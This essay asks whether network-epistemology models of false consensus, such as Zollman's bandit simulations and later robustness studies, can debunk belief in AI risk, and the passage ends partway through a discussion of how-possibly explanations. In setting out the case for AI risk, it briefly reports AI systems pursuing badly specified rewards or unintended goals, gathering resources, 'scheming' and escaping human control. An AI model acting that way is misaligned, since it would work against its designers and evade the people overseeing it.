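# Can network models of false consensus debunk belief in AI risk?

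## What is the argument that AI risk belief is a product of its social network?

AI risk belief is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence carries a substantial chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who hold it disagree widely about how large the chance is. The philosopher Émile Torres cites two well-known estimates in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025). The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at about one in ten, counting some outcomes short of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings drew many of today's researchers into the subject, puts the chance of annihilation at more than 95%.

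Some critics suspect that people believe in AI risk more because of their social circle than because of anything they have learned about AI. Believers read the same forums, rely on the same few funders and often share offices and friends, and such a group might convince itself of something false without anyone lying. Researchers in network epistemology, which studies how the pattern of communication in a group affects its members' beliefs, have built simulations in which this happens. Together, the suspicion and the simulations seem to give people a reason to abandon the belief in AI risk, or at least to hold it less firmly.

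### The belief and its neighbours

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, summarise the usual case for believing in AI risk. Proponents argue that as AI systems grow more capable, they will gain agency, roughly the ability to take sequences of actions towards long-term goals without human supervision. Their goals will then probably conflict with human flourishing, partly because gathering resources helps a system achieve almost any goal. Proponents point to existing systems that learned by trial and error and ended up pursuing a badly specified reward or a goal their designers never intended.

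People can believe in AI risk without expecting a machine to escape human control. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, locates the danger in the power that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would confer, and in lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Finding rogue machines implausible is therefore not enough reason to dismiss AI risk, though Nielsen thinks many people dismiss it for that reason.

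Belief in AI risk is distinct from the belief that dangerous systems will arrive soon, though the two are easy to confuse. Torres, a fierce critic of the AI risk community, distinguishes them in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig in October 2025. Torres wrote that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default, but that nobody is anywhere close to building one.

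Another neighbouring claim is that AI safety deserves priority over other causes. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes a scenario of extinction or subjugation that its proponents consider far more important than any other problem. One can hold the priority claim without AI risk belief. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* is the transcript of a 2023 conversation between Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In it, Gebru recalls an acquaintance telling her more than a decade earlier that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence would make AI the most important problem, because so many people might live in the future. Anyone who accepts this reasoning can rank AI first while thinking catastrophe very unlikely. Showing that the reasoning is the peculiar product of a small circle would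 therefore weaken the priority claim but might not affect AI risk belief.

### How the concern grew

Worry about AI risk is older than the community now associated with it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines would bring the catastrophe of machine dominance closer. *The AI Doomers*, a podcast episode in which two prominent believers make their case, traces the present movement to the Extropians, techno-optimists of the 1980s, and to Yudkowsky. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that destroys everything in pursuit of a trivial goal, in a 2003 paper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre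 at Berkeley in 2016. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum for "rationalists", people who try to improve their own reasoning. Its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits authors only once existing members trust them. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed the subject as fringe.

Money and recruits came through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that began in Oxford and tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Its best-known AI funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. AlgorithmWatch puts Coefficient's spending on AI safety research at $336 million; Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, counts more than $205 million since January 2024 for groups working on "transformative AI". Donors from the same circle pay for training programmes such as MATS, where applications rose about twentyfold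 in three years. The UCSC Science & Justice Research Center (2025), announcing a talk by the researcher Shazeda Ahmed, describes overlapping communities that merged and now sustain themselves through web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. By 2023 the concern had spread well beyond the forums. Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

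### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and Torres use the same history to criticize these movements. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements overlap and, according to Gebru and Torres, share a hope that technology will bring humanity a posthuman future in space. Torres, who spent years in the longtermist movement, explains in the 2023 Truthdig conversation that the acronym began as a way to save space. Just to introduce Bostrom, they would have had to say that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, was a close colleague of the leading cosmist, had helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Gebru adds that people in these movements "all go to the same conferences".

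The TESCREAL label covers both a set of ideas and a group of people who know each other. Torres sees the ideas as a cohesive whole dating back to the late 1980s. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative and describes the beliefs as only loosely connected. A network argument can largely avoid this disagreement because it relies on claims about conferences and shared offices, which could be true even if the seven -isms never formed a single doctrine.

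The critique is mainly aimed at the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability), rather than at belief in AI risk. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace that drive to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century and urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, introduces the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* by asking how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Someone could accept their whole answer and still think that AGI, if built, would probably kill everyone.

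### What a debunking argument is

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it. Suppose a man is certain that a bridge is unsafe, then remembers that he got the idea from a dream. The dream had no connection to the bridge's condition, so he would have been just as certain if the bridge had been safe. Unless he has other evidence, he should stop being certain.

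People who argue in this way about AI risk may be after any of three conclusions, and they often slide between them.

- The belief is false. In the example, this would mean that the bridge is safe, which does not follow from the dream. To show that AI will probably not cause a catastrophe, a critic needs direct evidence, that is, evidence about AI systems themselves.
- The belief is unjustified. This is debunking in the strict sense. Whether it succeeds depends on what else the believers have to go on, just as the man would be in a better position if he had also seen rust.
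- Outsiders should not defer to those who hold the belief. Someone who cannot assess the arguments may be tempted to reason that so many clever people can hardly all be wrong. This conclusion blocks that inference, and it can hold even when some of the believers have excellent reasons, since the outsider has no way to tell.

Suppose an outsider starts with odds of 1 to 99 in favour of a claim and doubles them for each expert who endorses it. Ten experts who reached their views independently take the odds to 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. If nine of the ten are only repeating the tenth, the odds are 2 to 99, or about 2%. A real community will fall somewhere between these extremes. The outsider's confidence therefore depends heavily on how much the experts deferred to one another, even though that deference doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

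### The network version

With these pieces in place, the argument runs:

1. Certain networks can produce false consensus, a state in which every member of a group has settled on the same wrong answer.
2. The AI risk community is such a network.
3. The network is therefore the best explanation of that community's consensus.
4. So people should drop AI risk belief, or discount it.

Someone who thinks the belief is false or unjustified would use "drop" in the last line, while someone who only wants outsiders to stop treating the number of believers as evidence would use "discount".

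The first premise comes from the modellers, who assert it of simulated groups and mostly have no position on AI to defend. The critics focus on the second. Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) describes an overwhelmingly white and male group, based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, whose ideology now drives the AI research agenda. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who reject the case for doom, say that the AI safety community has a central figure, Yudkowsky, but no central argument. They treat his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the closest thing to a canonical statement of the case.

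Transformer gives the most detail. Staff move between AI companies, evaluators and grantmakers, and a safety researcher in the San Francisco area will usually have close friends, colleagues or partners at a leading AI company or in the same office. The article warns that in such a bubble "groupthink may be mistaken for truth". It also quotes researchers who compare the study of AI "scheming" to the failed ape-language research of fifty years ago. The article argues that the field's ideas get too little scrutiny, which matters even more if the stakes are as high as the field believes, but it does not conclude that AI risk belief is false.

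The law professor Kevin Frazier disputes the second premise. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) argues that the community draws members from many countries and professions, including people with money at stake in AI's success, and that this variety protects it from being dismissed as insular. He and Transformer disagree partly because they define membership differently. Frazier counts anyone who shares the concern, which is bound to make the community look varied, while Transformer looks at people who work, live and apply for grants together, which is bound to make it look close. Frazier also grants that many members arrived through effective altruism, and a belief can spread to twenty countries from a single source. His evidence counts against the community being one social clique, but it is much weaker evidence that its members reached their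 views independently.

Hardly anyone asserts the third premise in its network form. Gebru comes closest in the 2023 Truthdig conversation, when she tries to explain Bengio's change of mind. She says he was outside the TESCREAL circle until he talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode". Her account does identify a social link, but good arguments also spread through conversation, and she does not discuss what Tegmark said. In the same exchange, Torres recalls years of struggle to persuade people like Hinton and Bengio, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that contact with the community was enough. For a deeper cause, Gebru points to motives and money. She suggests that scientists may want to feel important, and that the "secular religion" of saving humanity suits the billionaires who fund it. Whether or not they are right, these explanations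 differ from the one in the models, where inquirers reach a false consensus without any bad motive.

Torres's account also unintentionally creates a problem for anyone who would base the third premise on the TESCREAL critique. Torres divides the bundle into accelerationists, who think the chance that AGI kills everyone is low, and "doomers", who think it is high. Both schools share the same history and vision of the future. If the same milieu produced both, belonging to it cannot by itself explain belief in AI risk, though it might explain why its members find the question so absorbing. A network explanation would have to identify a smaller group within the bundle and show that its ties caused the difference in belief.

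Torres's estimate of the danger from AI has changed while Torres's judgment of the AI risk community has stayed harsh, which shows that the two are only loosely connected. Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* reports that Torres argued in an early article that superintelligence could wipe us out. By June 2023, in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres had changed sides. That essay is hostile to TESCREAL, but it rejects the extinction scenario for other reasons. It argues that nobody had given a plausible account of how an AGI could kill every human, and that replying that it might use means beyond our understanding leaves nothing meaningful to discuss. In the 2025 journal article, Torres is "quite skeptical" of the doomer stance. Yet the October 2025 Truthdig essay goes further on one point than Yudkowsky and Soares,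 who think humans could in principle learn to control a superintelligence. Torres disagrees and concludes that annihilation is inevitable if anyone ever builds one. The two 2025 positions may be compatible if Torres mainly doubts that such a machine is coming.

Simulations would set a network argument apart from an ordinary complaint about cliques, but a non-exhaustive search found no published simulation of the AI risk community. The closest result, *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (2024), models how beliefs spread in general. To apply the models to this case, someone would have to measure the community's density (the share of possible links inside it that exist) and its insularity (the degree to which its links stay inside), build a simulated group to match, and see what that group comes to believe. The four-step argument is therefore a reconstruction that combines results from modelling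 work that was not about AI with critics' descriptions of the community. None of these critics used the models or defends the whole argument.

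## How can honest people who share their evidence agree on something false?

The network argument starts from the claim that some networks can lead honest inquirers into a false consensus. Support for this claim comes mainly from agent-based models, computer simulations in which many simple agents follow rules and the modeller observes the outcome for the group. The best-known one is in the philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Zollman simulated scientists who never lie and who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Some groups still settled on the wrong answer, and this happened more often when everyone could see everyone else's results.

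### The model

Zollman took the mathematics from a 1998 paper by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It describes a bandit problem, in which people repeatedly choose between options of unknown quality and learn about an option only when someone tries it. (A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine.) Suppose a group of doctors has an old drug, A, that they know cures half of all patients. A company releases a new drug, B. The doctors know that B is either slightly better or slightly worse than A, but not which.

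Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, give the clearest statement of the set-up. A succeeds with probability 0.5. B succeeds with probability 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e, where e is some small number. Each doctor starts with a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how probable she thinks it is that B is the better drug. The simulation then repeats the same round many times:

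1. Every doctor whose credence is above 0.5 gives B to her next n patients. The others give A.
2. Each doctor counts her successes and reports them, fully and accurately, to her neighbours, meaning the doctors with whom she has a link.
3. Each doctor revises her credence using her own results and her neighbours' results.

Zollman ended a run when every doctor had credence above 0.9999 that B was better, or when every doctor was using A. Once they all use A, their beliefs can no longer change. A cures half of all patients whether B is better or worse, so the doctors learn nothing about B by using A.

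The revision in step 3 follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a doctor learns of n trials of B with k successes. If B is better, the probability of that exact series of results is (0.5 + e)^k × (0.5 − e)^(n − k). If B is worse, the two brackets change places. Dividing one expression by the other gives the factor by which her odds change:

new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + e)/(0.5 − e))^(2k − n)

Odds here are the credence divided by one minus the credence, so a credence of 0.9 means odds of 9. The exponent 2k − n is the number of successes minus the number of failures. The odds rise when successes outnumber failures, fall when failures outnumber successes, and stay the same when the two are equal. A doctor gives a colleague's data exactly the same weight as her own. She could also infer something from a colleague's choice of drug about results that the colleague has seen and she hasn't, but Zollman's agents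 update only on the results themselves.

### Three doctors and some bad luck

Suppose B is the better drug and e is 0.1, so B cures 60% of patients, but the doctors are unsure whether it cures 60% or 40%. Each success multiplies a doctor's odds that B is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Ruth, Sam and Tess start with credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 that B is better. All three favour B, so each tries it on ten patients. On average each should see six successes, but Ruth and Sam see only three each, and Tess sees five.

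If everyone shares with everyone, each doctor learns of 11 successes and 19 failures. The eight extra failures divide everyone's odds by 1.5^8, or about 25.6. Even Tess's odds drop from 9 to 0.35, a credence of 0.26. All three switch to A and never test B again, so the group loses the better drug even though every member reported honestly and reasoned correctly.

If the doctors are instead arranged in a line with Sam in the middle, Ruth and Tess each talk only to him, so Tess never hears about Ruth's patients. She sees 8 successes in 20 trials, four more failures than successes. Her odds fall only to 1.78, a credence of 0.64, so she keeps prescribing B.

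| Doctor | Starting credence | Own successes | Credence if all share | Credence in a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.60 | 3 of 10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Sam | 0.70 | 3 of 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Tess | 0.90 | 5 of 10 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Tess's results can still bring the others back to B. If she has average luck from here on, with six successes in every ten patients, three more rounds will return Sam to 0.51, and he will resume testing. Ruth, who sees only Sam's results, will need about four average rounds from him before she returns to B too. But there is about one chance in six that Tess has four or fewer successes in the next round. That would push her below 0.5 as well, and with nobody testing B, they would get no new evidence to change their minds.

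Cutting every link would not have helped. With only their own results, Ruth and Sam would have fallen to 0.23 and 0.32 and given up on B, and Tess would have had no way to tell them they were wrong. The line works because it keeps one batch of unlucky results from reaching Tess while still letting her share her later results.

With e = 0.1, the chance that full sharing makes all three doctors quit in the first round is only about 2%, but in Zollman's own illustration the equivalent chance is 16%. Four medical researchers have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better than the old one, so only the last two test it. The new treatment is in fact better, but each test has a 0.4 chance of pointing slightly the wrong way. If both tests do so and the researchers pool the results, all four credences end up below 0.5 and everyone abandons the treatment. If the most hopeful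 researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would have fallen to about 0.56 and she would have run another experiment.

### Which errors last

In this model, a lasting error always involves underrating an option that nobody tests any more, because an option that people still test keeps producing data that correct their opinion of it. Suppose B is really the worse drug, with a cure rate of 40%, and Tess starts out 90% sure that it is better. She prescribes it to ten patients each round, and on average four recover. A round with that result divides her odds that B is better by 2.25, so after three such rounds her confidence is below 50% and she goes back to A. Zollman notes that when the familiar option is the better one, his groups always end up choosing it, and the network affects only how long they take.

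Such an error also leaves the agents fairly unsure. After the disaster with full sharing, Tess still thinks there is about a one-in-four chance that B is better. The doctors agree on what to prescribe, and their agreement can last even if none of them is confident.

This mechanism fits AI risk belief awkwardly. Agents in the Bala-Goyal model go wrong by dropping an unfamiliar option too soon, whereas the critics describe a small circle that took up an unfamiliar claim, grew confident of it and kept working on it. The academics who for years dismissed AI risk as fringe would fit better, if they turn out to have been mistaken. Anyone who uses the mechanism to argue against AI risk belief has to say which option the believers stopped testing. A community might, for example, stop looking into the possibility that ordinary engineering will keep advanced AI under control. But the mechanism keeps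 a community wrong only if evidence about the neglected option stops arriving, and companies go on building and testing AI systems whatever anybody believes about extinction. How much those systems reveal about a future catastrophe is part of the dispute.

### How large the effect is

Bala and Goyal proved their results for infinite groups. If infinitely many agents stand in a line and each sees only the neighbours on either side, then under mild assumptions about their starting beliefs the group is certain to find the better option. If everyone can also see the same few agents, a "royal family", the group can settle on the worse option, because a bad run of results from those few reaches the whole population at once.

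Zollman asked whether something similar happens in small groups, and whether the royal family does harm because it is prominent or because it adds links. He compared a ring, where each agent has two neighbours; a wheel, which is a ring with one agent whom everyone can see; and a fully connected group. In 10,000 runs of each, the ring found the truth most often and the fully connected group least often. Nobody in a fully connected group is more prominent than anyone else, so prominence could not be the cause. He then tested every possible network of three to six agents. Among the six-agent networks, density predicted success better than any other standard measure, and less dense networks succeeded more often. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any link would have split the group in two.

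Groups with fewer connections reach the truth more often, though more slowly, a finding now known as the Zollman effect. In one replication with ten agents, a difference of 0.001 between the drugs and 1,000 patients per agent per round, the ring succeeded in 97% of runs and the fully connected group in 89%. Even the worst network was therefore right about nine times in ten, although the drugs barely differed. Anyone who attributes a real consensus to the density of its network is appealing to an outcome that happens in a minority of runs.

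A short calculation explains the 0.89 success rate. When B is better, an agent who starts with credence c and keeps receiving data about B has a chance of at most (1 − c)/c of ever falling below 0.5. For Tess that is one in nine. If e is very small, the true chance is close to this limit. In a fully connected group everyone sees the same data, so the most confident agent is always the last to give up B, and the group gives up B exactly when that agent does. Zollman drew the starting credences evenly from 0 to 1. With ten agents, the limit for the most confident one averages about one in nine, which leaves a success rate of 0.89. In a ring the agents see different data, so misleading results have to turn up in several places before the whole group gives up B.

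Agents in sparse groups change their choice less readily. Zollman compared fully connected groups of six with the most reliable six-agent network. After disappointing results with B, about four times as many agents changed their choice in the fully connected groups as in that network. When only one agent was still testing B, the fully connected groups were almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

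That inertia slows learning, because accurate results spread as slowly as misleading ones. Rosenstock and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents with the same tiny difference between the options. The fully connected groups succeeded in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the rings succeeded in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

### When the effect disappears

Zollman believed that the ring would do better than the wheel, and the wheel better than the fully connected group, whatever the model's parameter values. Rosenstock and colleagues checked this with a robustness analysis, which tests whether a model's result holds when its parameters and assumptions change. They kept ten agents and 1,000 trials per round and gradually raised B's probability of success. At 0.51, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points, and from 0.525 upwards it was zero.

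The update rule shows why the sparse network's advantage vanishes so quickly. With a success rate of 0.501, an average batch of 1,000 trials multiplies the odds by only 1.008, and nearly half of all batches contain more failures than successes. With 0.525, an average batch multiplies the odds by about 150. Misleading batches are then rare and the next good one outweighs them, so a sparse network has hardly any misleading results to keep from spreading.

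Larger batches also shrank the ring's lead, and so did much larger groups. With 100 agents, the lead was less than one percentage point. A fully connected group of that size pools a lot of data and almost always includes someone who starts out nearly certain that B is better. The calculation above puts its failure rate at about one in 99, close to what the simulation produced. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the fully connected group do better than the ring in this version of the model. They conclude that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard, and that people should worry somewhat less about such effects in real communities, since nobody knows which settings represent those communities best.

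This limit offers believers in AI risk little reassurance. Whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is presumably a hard question in the relevant sense, since the evidence is thin and people disagree about what it indicates, so the effect could occur there if it occurs anywhere.

Besides facing a hard problem, the group must have no other way to keep testing both options. In a 2016 model by Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld, agents sometimes try the option they currently think is worse. Rosenstock and colleagues report that when agents explore a lot in this way, the fully connected group does better than the ring. Stubbornness can also keep both options under test. In a 2010 version of his model, which he applied to stomach ulcer research, Zollman gave some groups very firm starting opinions, and among those groups the fully connected ones did best. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic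 Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* (2018), point out that this reversal depends on when he stopped the simulation. Given enough time, the stubborn agents find the truth in every network, because they keep testing both options until the data are clear.

Caution has a similar effect. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed several of Zollman's simplifying assumptions and found that the influence of connectedness depends heavily on context. According to Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, the change that mattered most was making agents hesitate before they abandon their current theory. The ring then loses its advantage even on hard problems, and better-connected groups may do best. Letting the agents criticise one another did not produce this result on its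 own.

Suppose the three doctors share everything and all fall below 0.5, but have agreed beforehand to give any drug one more round before they drop it. With average luck, they see 18 successes in the next 30 patients. Tess returns to 0.80 and Sam to 0.51 after that one round. Sam needed three rounds when the doctors stood in a line, so full sharing now speeds up the recovery. Real researchers often have reasons to persist with an idea after a bad result, such as a grant with two years left, so this is a serious limit on the model.

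The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) explains the models in terms of a trade-off between exploitation, using existing ideas, and exploration, searching for new ones. The models assume that doctors who prescribe A learn nothing about B, which makes the trade-off total. That assumption is also suspect, because it seldom holds for scientists. Someone who works on one theory regularly runs into findings that it can't explain and a rival can, so she learns about the rival without having worked on it.

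AnneMarie Borg, Šešelja and two colleagues built a model on this idea. As Šešelja describes it, each theory is a collection of arguments, some of which attack arguments in the rival theory. Agents explore the theory they prefer and discover attacks on it and defences against those attacks. More contact helped these groups under a wide range of conditions. A poorly connected agent may read a few studies in favour of a theory and never hear that other researchers failed to replicate them. Isolation in this model shields people from criticism, rather than protecting them from misleading results as it does in Zollman's. This is closer to Transformer's complaint that AI safety's ideas get too little scrutiny.

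Even in these models, contact helps only under some conditions. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, Zollman notes that the benefit depends on how agents share and whether they are willing to pass on arguments against their own position.

### Experiments with people

Several models built quite differently from Zollman's give similar results. In a landscape model, agents search a large space of possible solutions for the best one, like hikers looking for the highest peak in fog. Anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach the top of a smooth landscape, but on a rugged one agents can easily stop on a minor hill, and a group that shares its findings too quickly may gather on the same one. Šešelja cites a 2007 model by David Lazer and Allan Friedman in which highly connected groups did worse on complex problems for this reason.

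Psychologists have given people similar tasks. Winter Mason and colleagues in 2008, and Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd in 2016, had participants solve problems while linked through computer networks. According to Šešelja, both teams found that less connected groups did better, because their members kept trying different approaches. Rosenstock and colleagues add that in the 2008 experiment sparse networks seemed to help on the harder searches, where the models predict a benefit.

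A 2012 experiment by Mason and Duncan Watts had the opposite result. Šešelja reports that better-connected groups did better, and she attributes the difference to the experiment's design. Participants who used a solution found by others could still search for a better one by themselves. Zollman's survey, however, lists this experiment among those in which limiting information can help. Šešelja's account should probably carry more weight, since she describes the design and the result, while Zollman only names the study in a list.

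Both accounts are compatible with the idea that connections do harm when copying others stops people from exploring, which gives some support to the mechanism in the models. But this is weak evidence about research communities, because the experimenter who sets the task also decides how much participants give up by exploring. The groups are also small, and Zollman observes that one can rearrange the contacts of five or ten people in a laboratory but would struggle to do so for a thousand. Finally, participants who solve puzzles for an afternoon have no careers or friendships that depend on the answer, and that dependence is much of what critics of the AI risk community have in mind.

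### Sharing evidence and sharing verdicts

Zollman's agents share raw results, whereas people more often share conclusions, and recent work suggests that this difference matters a great deal. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025), Assaad used the same evidence to compare agents who shared their test results, agents who averaged their beliefs with those of their neighbours, agents who reported only "yes" or "no", and agents who did not communicate. In each run, ten agents tried to work out whether a hypothesis was true, and each carried out one test per round for 100 rounds. The hypothesis was always true, and between 51% and 90% of tests supported it, depending on the run.

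When the agents read the evidence correctly, sharing results worked best and averaging came second, and both worked better than not communicating. Only the yes-or-no reports led to false consensus. They did so often, sometimes even when agents working alone would all have found the truth. Sharing results could not lead agents into Zollman's trap in these runs, because every agent kept testing whatever it believed.

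The reports mislead agents because they are counted again every round. Assaad's agents treat a neighbour's "no" as another negative test. Suppose 60% of tests are correct, so that each positive test multiplies an agent's odds by 1.5. Suppose also that the agent has eight neighbours who were unlucky at the start and now all say "no". In one round, their reports divide its odds by about 25.6, while its own positive test multiplies them by 1.5. The same happens in the next round, although the neighbours may have learned nothing new. Soon the agent says "no" as well. Tess gave up on B while still thinking it had one chance in four, but these agents become almost certain that the answer is "no".

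This comes much nearer to what critics of AI risk belief suspect. Here the experts make the same mistake about one another as the outsider in the previous section, who counted ten experts when nine of them were repeating the tenth. It would support the network argument only if believers repeatedly treat each other's verdicts as new evidence. Assaad doubts that the yes-or-no model describes scientists well, since they usually publish their data and methods along with their conclusions. Believers in AI risk also publish arguments and experiments at length. A simulation cannot show how many of their readers work through these and how many just note that a respected colleague is worried.

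Sharing raw evidence loses its advantage when people misread it. In another set of runs, Assaad gave each agent a small bias, so that some overrated the support for the hypothesis and others underrated it. On hard problems, the biased agents who shared results did worse than those who didn't, because more data moved some of them towards the wrong conclusion faster. Averaging did best, since the biases partly cancelled out. Averaging could not have removed the biases if they had all pointed the same way, and a community that recruits like-minded people might well have that problem.

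Economists have studied a related case in which people see only what others do or announce. Zollman's survey gives an example with a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. In turn, each person privately draws three marbles and announces a guess. You are fourth, and you draw two blue marbles and a red one, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two red marbles, which is at least as strong as your evidence for blue, and the second announcement adds to the evidence for red. So you say "red", and so does everyone after you. The whole group can be wrong even though their draws, taken together, support the right answer. Everyone reasons well, but after the first few announcements, people's guesses no longer reveal what they drew. Laboratory groups behave largely as the model predicts, although some participants stick to their own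 draw, which helps those who come after them.

Adding links does not reliably fix the problem. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, studies people who learn from others' actions and finds that a better-connected network may pass on more information or less. Someone who can see what many people before her did may ignore her own information, in which case the next person learns nothing new from her action. The best network depends on what kind of private information people receive.

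People with different kinds of evidence may need to share their overall judgments as well as their data, because they can't easily reconstruct each other's judgments from the details. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates a dispute between the mistaken theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and the correct theory that it takes up oxygen. Half the agents measured how much gas a burning substance absorbed, and half measured how its mass changed. When they told each other only what they expected to observe under each theory, the gas observers settled on phlogiston and the mass observers on oxygen, although the two groups were in constant contact. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen. The degree of support they shared reflected everything they had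 measured so far, so it was far more informative than Assaad's "yes" or "no".

Groups can also go wrong because their members prefer to act like their neighbours (*Conformity in Scientific Networks*, 2023), discount evidence from people who disagree with them (O'Connor and Weatherall, *Scientific Polarization*, 2017), or mostly meet people who already share their views (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, 2026).

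*Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026) uses the Bala-Goyal model to show that a group may learn better when its members somewhat resist evidence against their current view, because they keep testing options that others would have dropped. If they resist too much, they can't give up a bad belief, and the group splits into lasting camps. Zollman's survey finds the same pattern across the field. When members try different things for a while, the group benefits on hard problems but gains almost nothing on easy ones. Sparse networks, strong opinions and mild bias can all produce this variety, but they usually slow agreement and sometimes cause polarization.

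The survey's general conclusion is that a network's structure has no simple relationship to the beliefs that form in it. Even whether more connections make people's beliefs more reliable depends on the case. So if someone mapped every friendship, shared office and grant in the AI risk community and found it extremely dense, the models would not imply that its members were more likely to be wrong. One would also have to know what they tell each other, and whether they would still hear about evidence against their view.

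## What does a how-possibly explanation establish?

Zollman's simulations show that honest inquirers can settle on the wrong answer because of how they communicate. The network argument requires the more specific claim that the AI risk community reached its view in this way. A how-possibly explanation has the form "it is possible that p because q", while a how-actually explanation is the claim that "p because q" is true of the case at hand. Modellers mostly offer how-possibly explanations. According to Frey and Šešelja, Rosenstock and colleagues proposed reading Zollman's model as a how-possibly explanation after they saw how narrow the conditions for his effect were.

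Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about the value of how-possibly explanations. On some accounts, a how-possibly explanation of belief in AI risk would be a discovery about communities like the one that holds it, while on others, offering one might amount to little more than admitting that nobody has checked how the belief actually spread.

### The ladder in centre field

The idea of a how-possibly explanation comes from the philosophy of history. In *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, William Dray (1957) took an example from a radio broadcast of a baseball game. The announcer described a long fly ball that was about to hit high on the centre-field fence, then reported that the fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high could not work out how. Spectators could have told them that the fielder had run up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the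 back of centre field.

Hearing about the ladder only removes the listeners' reason for thinking that the fielder couldn't have made the catch. It doesn't explain why he made such an effort (the club might have threatened to cut his salary) or show that he was bound to succeed. Dray contrasted this kind of explanation with explaining "why-necessarily", which means showing that an event had to happen.

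He found the same pattern in history books. One historian presented the Earl of Strafford as a powerful man who opposed dissolving the Short Parliament in 1640, which makes it surprising that the Privy Council decided to dissolve it. The explanation is that Strafford arrived late for the meeting.

Telling the listeners only that the catch was possible would not have helped them much, since they already believed the announcer. Brainard (2020), in *How to Explain How-Possibly*, holds that a how-possibly explanation must by definition relieve an "imaginative frustration", so that someone who could not picture how something could happen now can.

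Dray's listeners accepted that the fielder had caught the ball and wondered only how. Similarly, the question of how so many informed and honest people could have got AI risk wrong arises only for someone who already has grounds for thinking that they did. The ladder that explained the catch also really existed. *Understanding With Models* (Verreault-Julien 2018) points out that Dray required a how-possibly explanation to identify a condition that actually held and that the event could not have happened without. A listener who merely guessed that there might be a ladder would have had only what Dray later called a possible how-possibly explanation. Critics who suggest that a dense network might have misled believers in AI risk have so far offered only a guess of this kind.

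### From Hempel to Bokulich

Dray was attacking Carl Hempel's theory that explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature and the conditions in place beforehand. Hempel replied that Dray had not found a separate kind of explanation. A good answer to "how could that be?" must address the asker's particular beliefs, but this requirement comes from the audience and doesn't make the answer a different kind of explanation. Explanations do differ in how well evidence supports them. What Hempel called a "potential explanation" has the right form, so the event would follow if the premises were true, but the premises may be false or nobody may know whether they are true.

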